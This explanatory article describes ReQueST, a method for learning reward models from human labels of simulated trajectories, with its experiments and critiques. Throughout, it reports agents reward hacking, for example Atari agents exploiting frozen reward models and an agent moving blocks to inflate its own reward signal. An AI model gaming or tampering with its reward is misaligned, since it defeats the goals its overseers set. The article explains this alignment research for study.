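# ReQueST: Siddharth Reddy's method for learning rewards from hypothetical behavior

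## What problem in reward learning did ReQueST set out to solve?

ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, is a method for teaching an artificial agent what a person wants. A computer model of the environment generates examples of what the agent might do. A person marks the steps in each example as good, neutral or unsafe, and a neural network learns to predict those judgments before anyone deploys the agent. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They wanted to keep agents from finding ways to score well without doing their job, and from doing damage while still learning.

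### Rewards and their dangers

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Games suit this kind of training because they come with a score, but most useful tasks don't. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would need a formula that takes the robot's sensor readings and gives a high value when the egg is properly scrambled and a low one otherwise, and it is not clear how to write one.

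A reward model is a network that learns from human judgments to predict how good a piece of behavior is. The agent trains on these predictions instead of a hand-written score. The person only has to recognize good behavior, which is often easier than producing or defining it.

Both kinds of score can lead to reward hacking, which is behavior that scores highly without doing what the person wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up could raise its total by emptying its bag onto the carpet and vacuuming up the same dust again. A learned reward has the same weakness wherever the network's predictions are wrong, and an agent seeking high scores will tend to end up in those situations.

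Safe exploration is the problem of learning a task without entering unacceptable states along the way. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two examples of such states: a mobile robot driving into a ditch, and an assistant program writing an embarrassing email to its user's boss. Trial and error is a poor way to learn to avoid these mistakes because making them even once is unacceptable.

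### Learning a reward from comparisons

ReQueST builds on the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, who showed that reward models could be used to train the deep neural networks of the time on fairly hard tasks. Their system ran three processes in parallel.

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the model currently predicts.
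2. The system cuts short clips, one to two seconds long, from what the agent has done and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent goes on with the updated model.

Fitting a reward to comparisons takes an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the chance of preferring a clip grows exponentially with its total reward:

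$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, *o* and *a* are the observation and action at each step, and r̂ is the reward the model assigns to that step. If the clips have equal total rewards, the formula gives even odds. If the first clip's total is one point higher, a person should prefer it about 73 percent of the time, and if it is three points higher, about 95 percent of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs.

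Human time was the main constraint, so the system selected which comparisons to show people. It trained an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons already collected. It then drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the models disagreed most. This rule was crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later dropped it after finding no gain over random choice. With either method, all the candidates came from behavior the agent had already carried out.

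With 700 human comparisons per task, agents performed nearly as well as conventional reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behavior nobody had a reward formula for, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

### What happened when the feedback stopped

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed. In one test they collected all the comparisons at the start rather than during training, and the agent performed poorly. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that its early clips did not contain, so a reward model that has seen only those clips captures just part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.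 The comparisons in these tests came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so careless human labeling cannot explain the result.

Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful training runs on nine Atari games, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real game score collapsed. They saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

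The practical lesson at the time was to have a person give feedback throughout training. When the agent exploits a loophole, clips of this appear among the comparisons, the person rates them lower, and the next version of the reward model closes the loophole. This is adequate in an Atari game, but the agent has to exploit the loophole before anyone can correct it.

### The 2018 research agenda

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, turned these findings into a research program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed five challenges that could keep reward models from working on harder tasks. ReQueST addresses four of them, to different degrees.

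| Challenge | What can go wrong | Role in ReQueST |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People cannot label enough behavior | Secondary aim: get more from each label |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model is wrong about states unlike those it trained on | Main aim |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits loopholes in the reward | Main aim, for errors in the reward model |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes cost too much to make even once | Main aim |
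| Reward-result gap | The agent fails to do what a correct reward asks for | Left to existing planning methods |

Leike and colleagues used the term "reward hacking" for two different problems. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by altering the stored number. ReQueST addresses reward gaming by looking for behavior that a reward model wrongly scores as good.

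The agenda also listed ten possible remedies: feedback during training, off-policy feedback, existing data such as films and prose, hierarchical feedback, natural language, model-based reinforcement learning, constraints that block certain actions, adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, and better inductive bias, meaning the built-in tendencies that shape how a network generalizes. Leike and colleagues suggested two of these, off-policy feedback and model-based reinforcement learning, for both reward hacking and unacceptable outcomes. ReQueST largely combines those two approaches.

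Off-policy feedback is feedback about states that the agent's own behavior has not reached. Leike and colleagues pointed out that people can judge an agent's actual behavior only after the outcome has happened. To prevent a bad outcome, they have to be able to condemn it in advance. Leike and colleagues suggested that a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, could create hypothetical scenarios for people to judge. They were not very hopeful about this approach, because the model would have to depict states that the agent had never visited, where its predictions are least reliable. The resulting videos might leave out important details or make no sense to people. They thought it might be more feasible to give this kind of feedback in words. ReQueST used a generative model despite these doubts.

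In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to plan. The reward model can then score outcomes during planning, so the agent can reject a disastrous plan before acting on it. Leike and colleagues briefly added that the environment model could also help collect feedback on outcomes that have not yet occurred, which is close to what ReQueST does.

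ReQueST also applies the ideas behind two other remedies on the list to simulated behavior. One is adversarial training, for which Leike and colleagues imagined agents that search for weaknesses in the reward model, with a person reviewing what they find. The other is the use of uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, which can show where a label would improve the model most. ReQueST does not attempt the agenda's more ambitious proposal, recursive reward modeling, in which agents help people evaluate work too complex to judge unaided.

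### Who made ReQueST

The agenda and the method are linked partly through the people who worked on both. Siddharth Reddy, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, did the work during an internship at DeepMind. His co-authors included his Berkeley advisers, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, as well as Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind, who had both worked on the 2017 comparison study, the Atari study and the 2018 agenda. Gabriella Bensinyor suggested the name, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

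Most of Reddy's other research is about systems that help people operate machines. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained a software copilot to assist a human pilot whose goal it could not observe, and tested it with 12 people playing a video game and four flying a real quadrotor. Reddy's doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), has a chapter on shared autonomy but none on ReQueST. Both lines of work start from the premise that people often cannot write down what they want in a form a machine can use, so the machine has to learn it from them.

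### The gap that remained

In 2018, most research on deep reinforcement learning took place in simulation, where, as Leike and colleagues observed, unacceptable outcomes do not exist. If an agent crashes, the researcher restarts the program. But a physical robot can break its own hardware or injure someone nearby, and a cooking robot can use a poisonous ingredient. Under their research agenda, an agent for such tasks must "learn about unsafe states without visiting them," which is impossible if it gets feedback only on real behavior.

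Suppose a delivery robot works on a floor with an open staircase. If the robot stays away from the stairs, no clip shows them, so nobody labels them as dangerous. The reward model's estimate for the stairs is then only a guess extrapolated from flat floor, and one day the shortest route may lead over the edge. If the robot does go to the stairs, a person can judge the clip, but only after the robot has fallen. A better rule for choosing clips does not help, because it can choose only from behavior that has already happened. Leike and Reddy concluded that existing methods of learning from human feedback could not be applied to tasks that require safe exploration.

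Research on safe exploration also left this gap. According to Reddy and colleagues, that work typically assumed the reward function and safety constraints were known, and tried to keep the agent within the constraints while it learned. Other researchers had used human feedback to detect or block unsafe actions. Such a detector can help keep a robot off the stairs, but the robot can't learn from it where to deliver the parcel. Reddy and colleagues wanted to learn the whole task, including its dangers.

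A state may also be missing from the data because it is rare. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it onto another. One possible reward function counts only the number of people harmed, while another forbids diverting the vehicle toward anyone. Suppose that in ordinary training either one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. The two functions then always lead to the same choice, so collecting more labels won't distinguish them. They disagree only when the current track has more people and the other track has some, so that is the situation to ask about, even if it seldom occurs.

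Reddy and colleagues formalize the task as a Markov decision process, a standard description of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The rule for these transitions, *T*, the distribution of starting states, and the true reward function, *R*, are all unknown, but a person can supply the value of *R* for any particular step when asked. Each question takes some of the person's time. The method has to build an estimate, R̂, from the answers. The goal is for an agent that follows R̂ to do well, as measured by *R*, in a test environment with the same *T* but possibly different starting states.

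## How does ReQueST find unsafe states and reward errors before the agent acts?

ReQueST first fits a model of how the environment responds to actions, then trains a reward model on a person's labels of imagined behavior. An agent uses both models to plan its actions.

Reddy and colleagues' simplest experiment is a 2D navigation task. The agent is a point on a square map with corners at (0, 0) in the lower left and (1, 1) in the upper right. There is a small round goal toward the lower left and a small round trap toward the upper right. During training the agent always starts at (0, 0), near the goal, but in the test it starts at (1, 1) and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

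The agent moves at most 0.01 per step, so crossing the map diagonally takes about 140 steps. An episode can last 1,000 steps, long enough for an agent in training to reach the trap, but it rarely does because the goal is nearby and it has no reason to go further. A reward model trained only on the agent's behavior in those episodes will therefore learn almost nothing about the trap.

### The three stages

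In the first stage, the researchers let a random policy wander through the training environment with no person involved, and fit a generative model to the trajectories it produces. A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions. One part of the generative model learns where episodes start. The other part, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they assign a likelihood to any trajectory:

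$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \; p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \; p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots p(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and action at each step, and *T* is the length of the trajectory. The formula has no term for how likely an agent is to choose each action, so the system can depict foolish behavior as long as the events are physically possible. For example, a trajectory in which a robot drives straight at a staircase can get a high likelihood if the fall looks realistic, but one in which the robot jumps across the room gets a low likelihood.

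Random wandering can itself lead the agent into danger. Reddy and colleagues point out that safe demonstrations by an expert could replace it, and that one generative model can serve many tasks in the same environment, so the agent doesn't have to risk accidents again for each task. In the navigation task, they avoided this risk by writing the dynamics by hand, setting the next position to the current position plus the velocity and a little random noise.

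The second stage is a loop:

1. The system synthesizes four hypothetical queries, which are imagined trajectories for a person to judge. Each one maximizes a different acquisition function, a score for how useful it would be to have a trajectory labeled.
2. The person labels every step in these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. The system adds the labels to its dataset and retrains the reward model on all of them.
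4. The system synthesizes new queries using the updated reward model, and the loop continues until the person is satisfied.

The loop is offline, in that the agent takes no real actions while it runs, but each round of questions depends on the person's answers to the last. This matters because Christiano and colleagues had found that agents did poorly when all the human feedback came at the start. ReQueST also finishes its reward model before the agent acts, but its questions change as the reward model does.

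The queries also help the person decide when to stop labeling. If the trajectories with the highest predicted reward look good and those with the lowest look bad, the reward model has probably captured the main features of the task. The person can also check the trajectories the model is most uncertain about. If these are easy to judge, the model still has something to learn, but if the person finds them hard too, more labels may not help much. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used the same stopping rule in a later test of the method. The rule relies on the person's judgment of a sample of behavior and gives no guarantee about the rest.

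In the third stage, the agent uses model predictive control (MPC). At each step it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward:

$$\max_{a_0, \ldots, a_H} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H} \hat{R}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

Here ŝ is the state that the dynamics model predicts at each step, starting from the agent's current state. *H* is how many steps ahead the agent plans, which is 500 in the navigation task. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again from the state it reaches. Other reinforcement learning algorithms could also train on the learned reward, but many learn by trial and error, which MPC avoids.

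### From labels to a reward

The reward model is a classifier. Given a state, an action and the next state, it estimates the probability that a person would call the step good, neutral or unsafe. Each label has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward is the average of these, weighted by the probabilities:

$$\hat{R}(s, a, s') = \sum_{c \,\in\, \{\text{good, neutral, unsafe}\}} p_\theta(c \mid s, a, s') \, R_c$$

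In the navigation task, a good step has a reward of 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. Suppose the reward model gives a step a 0.2 probability of being good, 0.7 of being neutral and 0.1 of being unsafe. The predicted reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.8, so the agent has reason to avoid the step even though it is twice as likely to be good as unsafe. The predicted reward is positive only when a step is more than ten times as likely to be good as unsafe.

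These values make the agent cautious, but it can still enter the trap. A plan that spends one step in the trap loses 10 points, so it would beat a safe plan if it gained 11 extra steps in the goal. Rahtz and colleagues distinguish soft safety constraints, which are meant to minimize time in unsafe states, from hard ones, which rule those states out. ReQueST's penalty is a soft constraint, which is enough on this map because going around a small trap takes only a few steps.

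The system gets the probabilities by averaging the predictions of an ensemble of four neural networks. All four train on the same labels but start from different random weights. Reddy and colleagues based this on *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which found that different starting weights and a different order of examples made the networks diverse enough. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse. Each resample has only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

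### Four reasons to ask a question

Reddy and colleagues used four acquisition functions to choose which questions the system asks. These are simpler substitutes for the value of information, which is how much a question would improve the agent's performance once deployed. Ideally, the system would ask the question with the highest value of information. Calculating this would mean working out, for each possible question, how the answers would change the reward model, what the best policy would then be, and how well that policy would do. This is intractable in environments with many continuous variables, and Reddy and colleagues also assume that the system does not know the test environment in advance.

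| Acquisition function | Trajectories it favors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, *J*ᵤ | Those on which the networks disagree | Get labels likely to change the reward model |
| High reward, *J*₊ | Those with the highest predicted reward | Expose reward hacking |
| Low reward, *J*₋ | Those with the lowest predicted reward | Find unsafe states |
| Novelty, *J*ₙ | Those unlike the trajectories already labeled | Cover a wide range of behavior |

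The first function measures how far each network's prediction is from the ensemble's average, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\text{disagreement on one step} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the label probabilities from one of the *m* networks, and p̄ is their average. *J*ᵤ is the average of this disagreement over all steps of the trajectory. In a simplified case with two networks and two labels, unsafe and neutral, one network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, so each network's divergence from it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is zero.

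The averaged prediction is an even split in both cases, so this function measures disagreement and ignores ambiguity. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes another common approach, which is to request a label for the example whose predicted label is closest to even odds. Applied to the averaged prediction, it would rate the two cases as equally useful. But a new label can settle a disagreement between networks, while it may change little if they have all correctly learned that people are split on a case.

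Disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal mistakes they all make. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters, the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same problem in reward models for language models. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but some forms remained because every member made similar errors.

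*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this kind of error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If several models all rate a response highly, the response may be good, or the models may all be overrating it by the same amount. The scores, and the disagreement between them, are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. In ReQueST, the outside evidence is the person's label, but the system first has to show the person the right trajectory.

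The second function, *J*₊, adds up the predicted reward over a trajectory. If the networks share an error that makes bad behavior look excellent, searching for high reward tends to find that behavior even when the networks agree. The person then labels it neutral or unsafe, and retraining corrects the error. A reward-seeking agent would look for the same errors, but ReQueST searches for them in simulated trajectories before the agent acts. *J*₊ is less useful for finding shared errors that give bad behavior only a moderate reward.

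The third function, *J*₋, is −*J*₊, so it produces queries with low predicted reward. These queries add unsafe states, which are rare in training data from ordinary behavior, and let the person check whether the model identifies unsafe states correctly. Reddy and colleagues included *J*₋ because it helped in practice to balance the unsafe examples against the others, not because they regard it as a stand-in for the value of information.

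The fourth function compares a trajectory with all those already labeled. It pairs each state in the new trajectory with each state in the old ones, computes −e^(−*x*) for each pair, where *x* is the distance between the two states, and averages the results. Each pair's value is −1 if the states are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Novelty is most useful at the beginning, when the networks have had too little training data for their disagreement or predicted rewards to be a good guide.

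### Keeping the questions answerable

A trajectory that maximizes one of these functions may make no sense to a person. Settles describes an early example from 1992, when Baum and Lang had people label handwritten characters that a learning algorithm had synthesized. Many of the images contained no recognizable symbol, only hybrids of several characters. ReQueST tries to prevent this by also rewarding trajectories that the generative model considers likely:

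$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

*J* is whichever acquisition function the system is using, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one trajectory has a *J* of 0.3 and a log-likelihood of −2, and another has a *J* of 0.6 and a log-likelihood of −10. With λ at 0, the system asks about the second, which is more informative. With λ at 0.1, the scores become 0.1 and −0.4, and it asks about the first. If λ is too low, the person may get queries that are impossible to interpret or that concern situations the agent will never meet. If it is too high, the queries stay close to familiar behavior and miss the unusual cases that ReQueST is supposed to find.

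The system finds the best trajectory by gradient-based optimization, which is the "trajectory optimization" in the method's name. It calculates how small changes to the imagined states and actions would affect the total score, adjusts the states and actions to raise the score, and repeats.

For navigation, Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0. Each query was a single step from (0, 0) to any point the system chose, even though the real agent could move only 0.01 at a time. These impossible jumps weren't a problem because the label depended only on where the step ended, and any point on the map is easy to judge.

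### What happened on the map

According to the *ReQueST* code repository, a program rather than a person supplied all the labels in the experiment. In the navigation task, it labeled a step good if the new position was in the goal, unsafe if it was in the trap, and neutral otherwise. This removes human error from the results, so the experiment tests how well the system chooses questions but provides little evidence of how well people can answer them.

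The reward model started with a few labeled demonstrations, which followed a roundabout path to the goal. They contained many neutral states, a few good ones and none from the trap. Since the good states lay above and to the right of the neutral ones, the model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The first high-reward queries therefore landed in the upper right corner, far past the goal. The simulated user labeled them neutral, and the model stopped predicting a high reward there. An agent trained on the uncorrected model would have had an incentive to go past the goal.

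After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries were mostly inside the goal and the low-reward queries mostly inside the trap. The uncertainty queries were mostly around the edges of both regions, which helped the model learn their exact shapes. The novelty queries were in the corners of the map and confirmed that neither region extended that far.

At first, the model had no unsafe examples to generalize from, so the low-reward queries could not be directed at the trap. The earliest queries were spread fairly evenly over the map, which made it likely that one would land in the trap and provide an example to guide later queries. This works on a small square with one sizable hazard, but hitting a rare hazard by chance would be much harder in an environment with thousands of variables.

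Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines in which the user gave feedback only on real behavior in the training environment. One, adapted from Christiano and colleagues, ran an MPC agent that followed the current reward model. The other ran a random policy. Each experiment used only three random seeds, but the differences were large.

ReQueST's reward model learned to classify all the unsafe states in the evaluation data as unsafe, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The baselines did not learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents never succeeded in the test. The paper's summary gives their failure rate as 75 percent, which must count only falls into the trap, since an agent can also miss the goal without being caught. Charts published by Leike and Reddy show crash rates of roughly 70 to 90 percent for the baselines.

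The same charts show that ReQueST's agent learned to avoid the trap more reliably than to reach the goal. Its crash rate fell to nearly zero, but it reached the goal in only about 60 to 80 percent of attempts.

To assess reward hacking, the researchers measured the reward model's false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that it wrongly classified as good. They used a fixed set of 100 expert and 100 random trajectories with a balanced mix of the three labels. With ReQueST, these mistakes became rare, while the baselines' models kept classifying the area past the goal as good. A model with a low average rate could still be wrong in a small region, and a planning agent is likely to find such regions, so it matters that ReQueST's agent also did well when deployed in the test.

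### Where the advantage came from

The baselines could not collect labels for imagined states and did not use the four acquisition functions. To separate the effects of these two differences, Reddy and colleagues also tried labeling positions drawn at random from the whole map. The acquisition functions produced an accurate reward model with fewer labels than random positions did, so carefully choosing which states to label helped.

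When the researchers removed the acquisition functions one at a time, performance in navigation suffered only without the uncertainty function. The other three may still have been useful, since the remaining functions may have compensated for whichever one was missing. But the result gives little support to the idea that high-reward queries are essential for correcting reward errors, at least on a map this simple. Disagreement is also not always a good way to choose queries. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than random choice for language reward models.

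The navigation task was also designed to favor imagined queries. Moving the start from one corner to the other creates a large distribution shift, so the agent meets different states in the test than in training. The researchers called this setup a sanity check and expected unrealistic queries to work best in it. When they tested the same methods from the original start at (0, 0), ReQueST performed the same as the baselines or worse. The same was true in a digit-recognition task. Without a shift, real trajectories already cover the states the agent will encounter, so labels for distant parts of the map are mostly wasted.

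## Can ReQueST avoid danger when its simulator has to be learned?

ReQueST can get a person's feedback on a danger only if its model of the environment can simulate that danger. This was easy in the navigation task because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand and allowed queries anywhere on the map. Nobody can write the dynamics of a busy warehouse or a mountain road by hand, so the system has to learn its simulator from recordings that a person or a machine must collect there.

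### What the 2019 experiments tested

The other two experiments in the 2019 paper used images. One used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and the agent's only action was to name the digit. The training images showed the digits 5 to 9, and the test images showed 0 to 4. The baseline could get labels only for training images, so it never got a label for any digit in the test. ReQueST synthesized its own images and did much better.

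But Reddy and colleagues had trained the image model behind those queries on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment, to keep the experiment simple. The experiment still tests whether the system picks useful images to label, but not whether a model can depict situations missing from its data. There were also no dynamics to learn, since each episode ended after a single guess.

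The remaining experiment used Car Racing, a top-down video game in which the agent controls steering, gas and brake. Here ReQueST did learn the game's dynamics. The researchers recorded random driving, trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and trained another to predict how those numbers change after each action.

| Task | Source of the environment model | λ (weight on realism) | What a query showed |
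|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Hand-written rule | 0 | One jump to any point on the map |
| MNIST | Images of all ten digits | 0.1 for uncertainty, 0.01 for novelty | One synthetic image |
| Car Racing | Random driving | ∞ | 50 steps of driving from a real frame |

With a finite λ, the optimizer can alter the imagined states. In Car Racing this produced clips that made no sense, even when λ was large. The researchers therefore used λ = ∞, which means that each clip started from a real frame and the optimizer changed only the actions, while the dynamics model predicted what happened next. This setting also gave the best results in the game. Its drawback is that a clip can show only what the dynamics model predicts, even if the prediction is wrong.

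ReQueST's agent covered more new road and kept off the grass better than agents whose reward models had learned from real driving. The clips those models learned from were repetitive and seldom showed the car off the road. Unlike in navigation, ReQueST did better here even though the training and test environments were the same. It also did better than a version that fed random actions to the same dynamics model, so the choice of queries mattered.

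Removing the low-reward queries, which showed the car driving off the road as fast as it could, hurt performance the most. In navigation, only the uncertainty queries were necessary, so the value of each acquisition function seems to depend on the task.

Car Racing is a weak test of avoiding serious danger, though. Reddy and colleagues set the reward at 10 for a good step and −1 for an unsafe one so that the agent would not drive too timidly. With those values, a step that is nine times as likely to be unsafe as good still has a positive predicted reward (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1). They measured crash rates and the detection of unsafe states only in navigation, where the dynamics were not learned. No experiment in the paper combined a learned simulator with a danger that the agent had strong reason to avoid. Leike and Reddy acknowledged that they had demonstrated the method only in simulated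 domains with relatively simple dynamics.

### Shah's objection

In the January 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah wrote that he liked the four kinds of query and thought they would make reward modeling more efficient. But he did not accept the claim that ReQueST could train an agent without visiting unsafe states, because of where the simulator's data has to come from.

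If a random policy collects the data, it will visit unsafe states, so the accidents will happen during data collection. If the data consists of safe human demonstrations, Shah argued, the generative model will give probability only to safe behavior. It will never produce a clip of an accident, so nobody will label one, and the reward model won't learn that accidents are bad. If an agent trained this way only imitated the demonstrators, it would never find anything like move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. If it departed from the demonstrations, it would eventually reach an unsafe state.

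Reddy and colleagues proposed spreading the cost of collecting random data over many tasks by reusing one simulator. This is reasonable where accidents only cost money. A company might accept a few dented robots in exchange for a simulator it can use for years. Reusing the simulator does not help where even one accident is unacceptable.

They also suggested training on records of past failures. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, went further and recommended including in the data past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers. Much of Shah's point then stands, since the simulator learns about danger from something close to a real accident.

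Shah's claim about safe data is less certain. A dynamics model trained only on careful driving will still make a prediction when the optimizer gives it the command to steer into a ditch, but that prediction may be wrong. Shah allowed that a model might generalize correctly to unsafe states, but thought it unlikely.

A wrong prediction could do more harm than a missing one. For example, a delivery robot's simulator might learn only from safe trips across a flat floor, where driving forward always leads to more floor. If the optimizer sends the imagined robot over the top of a staircase, the clip may show it rolling on as if the floor continued. A person would have no reason to mark that clip as unsafe, so the reward model would learn that the stairs are harmless. The realism term in the query search would not catch the mistake, because it uses the same simulator to estimate what is likely.

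Recent results are mixed on whether robot simulators fine-tuned only on successes can predict failures. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, fine-tuned a video model on only successful demonstrations and found that 90 percent of its predictions for failing actions on a real robot arm looked more like success than failure. When they added failures that they had carried out and checked, this fell to 33 percent. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned only on successes but still produced realistic failures, such as missed grasps.

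### A test with human explorers

In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with data from people, in a 3D world that the agent saw through a first-person camera. The agent had to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two were in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other version, the agent could bump into a pair of red blocks. The distance between the blocks set the reward that the environment sent to the agent, so moving them was a simple form of reward tampering. Each version came in three sizes, and the hazards were further from the apples in the larger arenas.

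The work went as follows.

1. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each steering through the arena by keyboard, 160 person-hours in all. They had instructions to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling or touching the blocks. Their 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames, trained the dynamics model.
2. The dynamics model generated 500 clips from random actions. A contractor drew a curve under each one with the mouse, high where the agent was close to an apple and at the very bottom where it was too close to a hazard. These curves, called reward sketches, trained the first reward model.
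3. The system searched for 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward. A contractor sketched those too, and the reward model trained again. All the sketching took about 10 person-hours.
4. The agent planned with both models in the real arena (itself a computer simulation, but one that the method treated as the outside world). It imagined 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and planned again.

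Rahtz and colleagues left out the uncertainty and novelty queries and replaced the original good, neutral and unsafe labels with sketches. When they tried the original labels for comparison, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no good examples to learn from. Sketches also give credit for getting closer to an apple, which happened in far more of the clips.

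In the cliff arena, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Even in its best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The falls during ReQueST's training were all mistakes by the contractors, and Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent them. After training, ReQueST's agent rarely fell.

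However, it was less capable, eating about two of the three apples on average while R2D2 ate all three. An agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

With the blocks, R2D2 hardly did the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the episode ended. ReQueST was the only method that collected apples there. It had a structural advantage because its reward came from a network trained on sketches, and moving the blocks could not raise that reward. ReQueST still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

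The comparison with R2D2 shows that ReQueST is much safer than trial and error, but R2D2 had no human recordings to learn from. Rahtz and colleagues did not run an imitation learner on the contractors' data, so it is hard to say how much of the safety came from the hypothetical queries and how much from careful people exploring first. They argue that imitation can do no better than its demonstrations, while ReQueST could in principle exceed them. The value of searching for clips is also unclear, because performance leveled off after roughly 250 sketches, which covered a mixture of random and optimized clips.

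### Learning about the cliff from its edge

Another comparison bears directly on Shah's objection. The dynamics model's training data included some accidents, because the contractors sometimes fell or touched a block. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an accident and trained a new dynamics model on the rest. They then generated new clips, collected new sketches and trained new reward models, so that no information from the accidents could affect the new agents. These agents were about as safe as the earlier ones, in both the cliff arena and the one with blocks.

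This is good evidence that a reward model can learn about danger even when the data is safe. The agent also wasn't just copying the contractors, since they had wandered around instead of collecting apples.

It worked because the reward model did not need examples of falls. The contractor was instructed to sketch the lowest value, −10 on a scale from −10 to 10, as soon as the agent got close to the edge or a block, and to use no value between −10 and zero. The penalty for being close to the edge applied even when the agent was also close to an apple. The reward model therefore learned to penalize a strip of safe ground around each hazard, and the simulator only had to depict that strip accurately. It could do so because the instructions for exploring included the edges among the places to visit.

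So the data was safe, but the people who made it had gone right up to the danger. A slip in a game only means a restart, but 160 hours of thorough exploration on a real cliff road would put the drivers at risk. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording people doing work they already do, which would add no accidents. But those people may have good reason to stay well away from the edge, and then the recordings would not show what it looks like from nearby.

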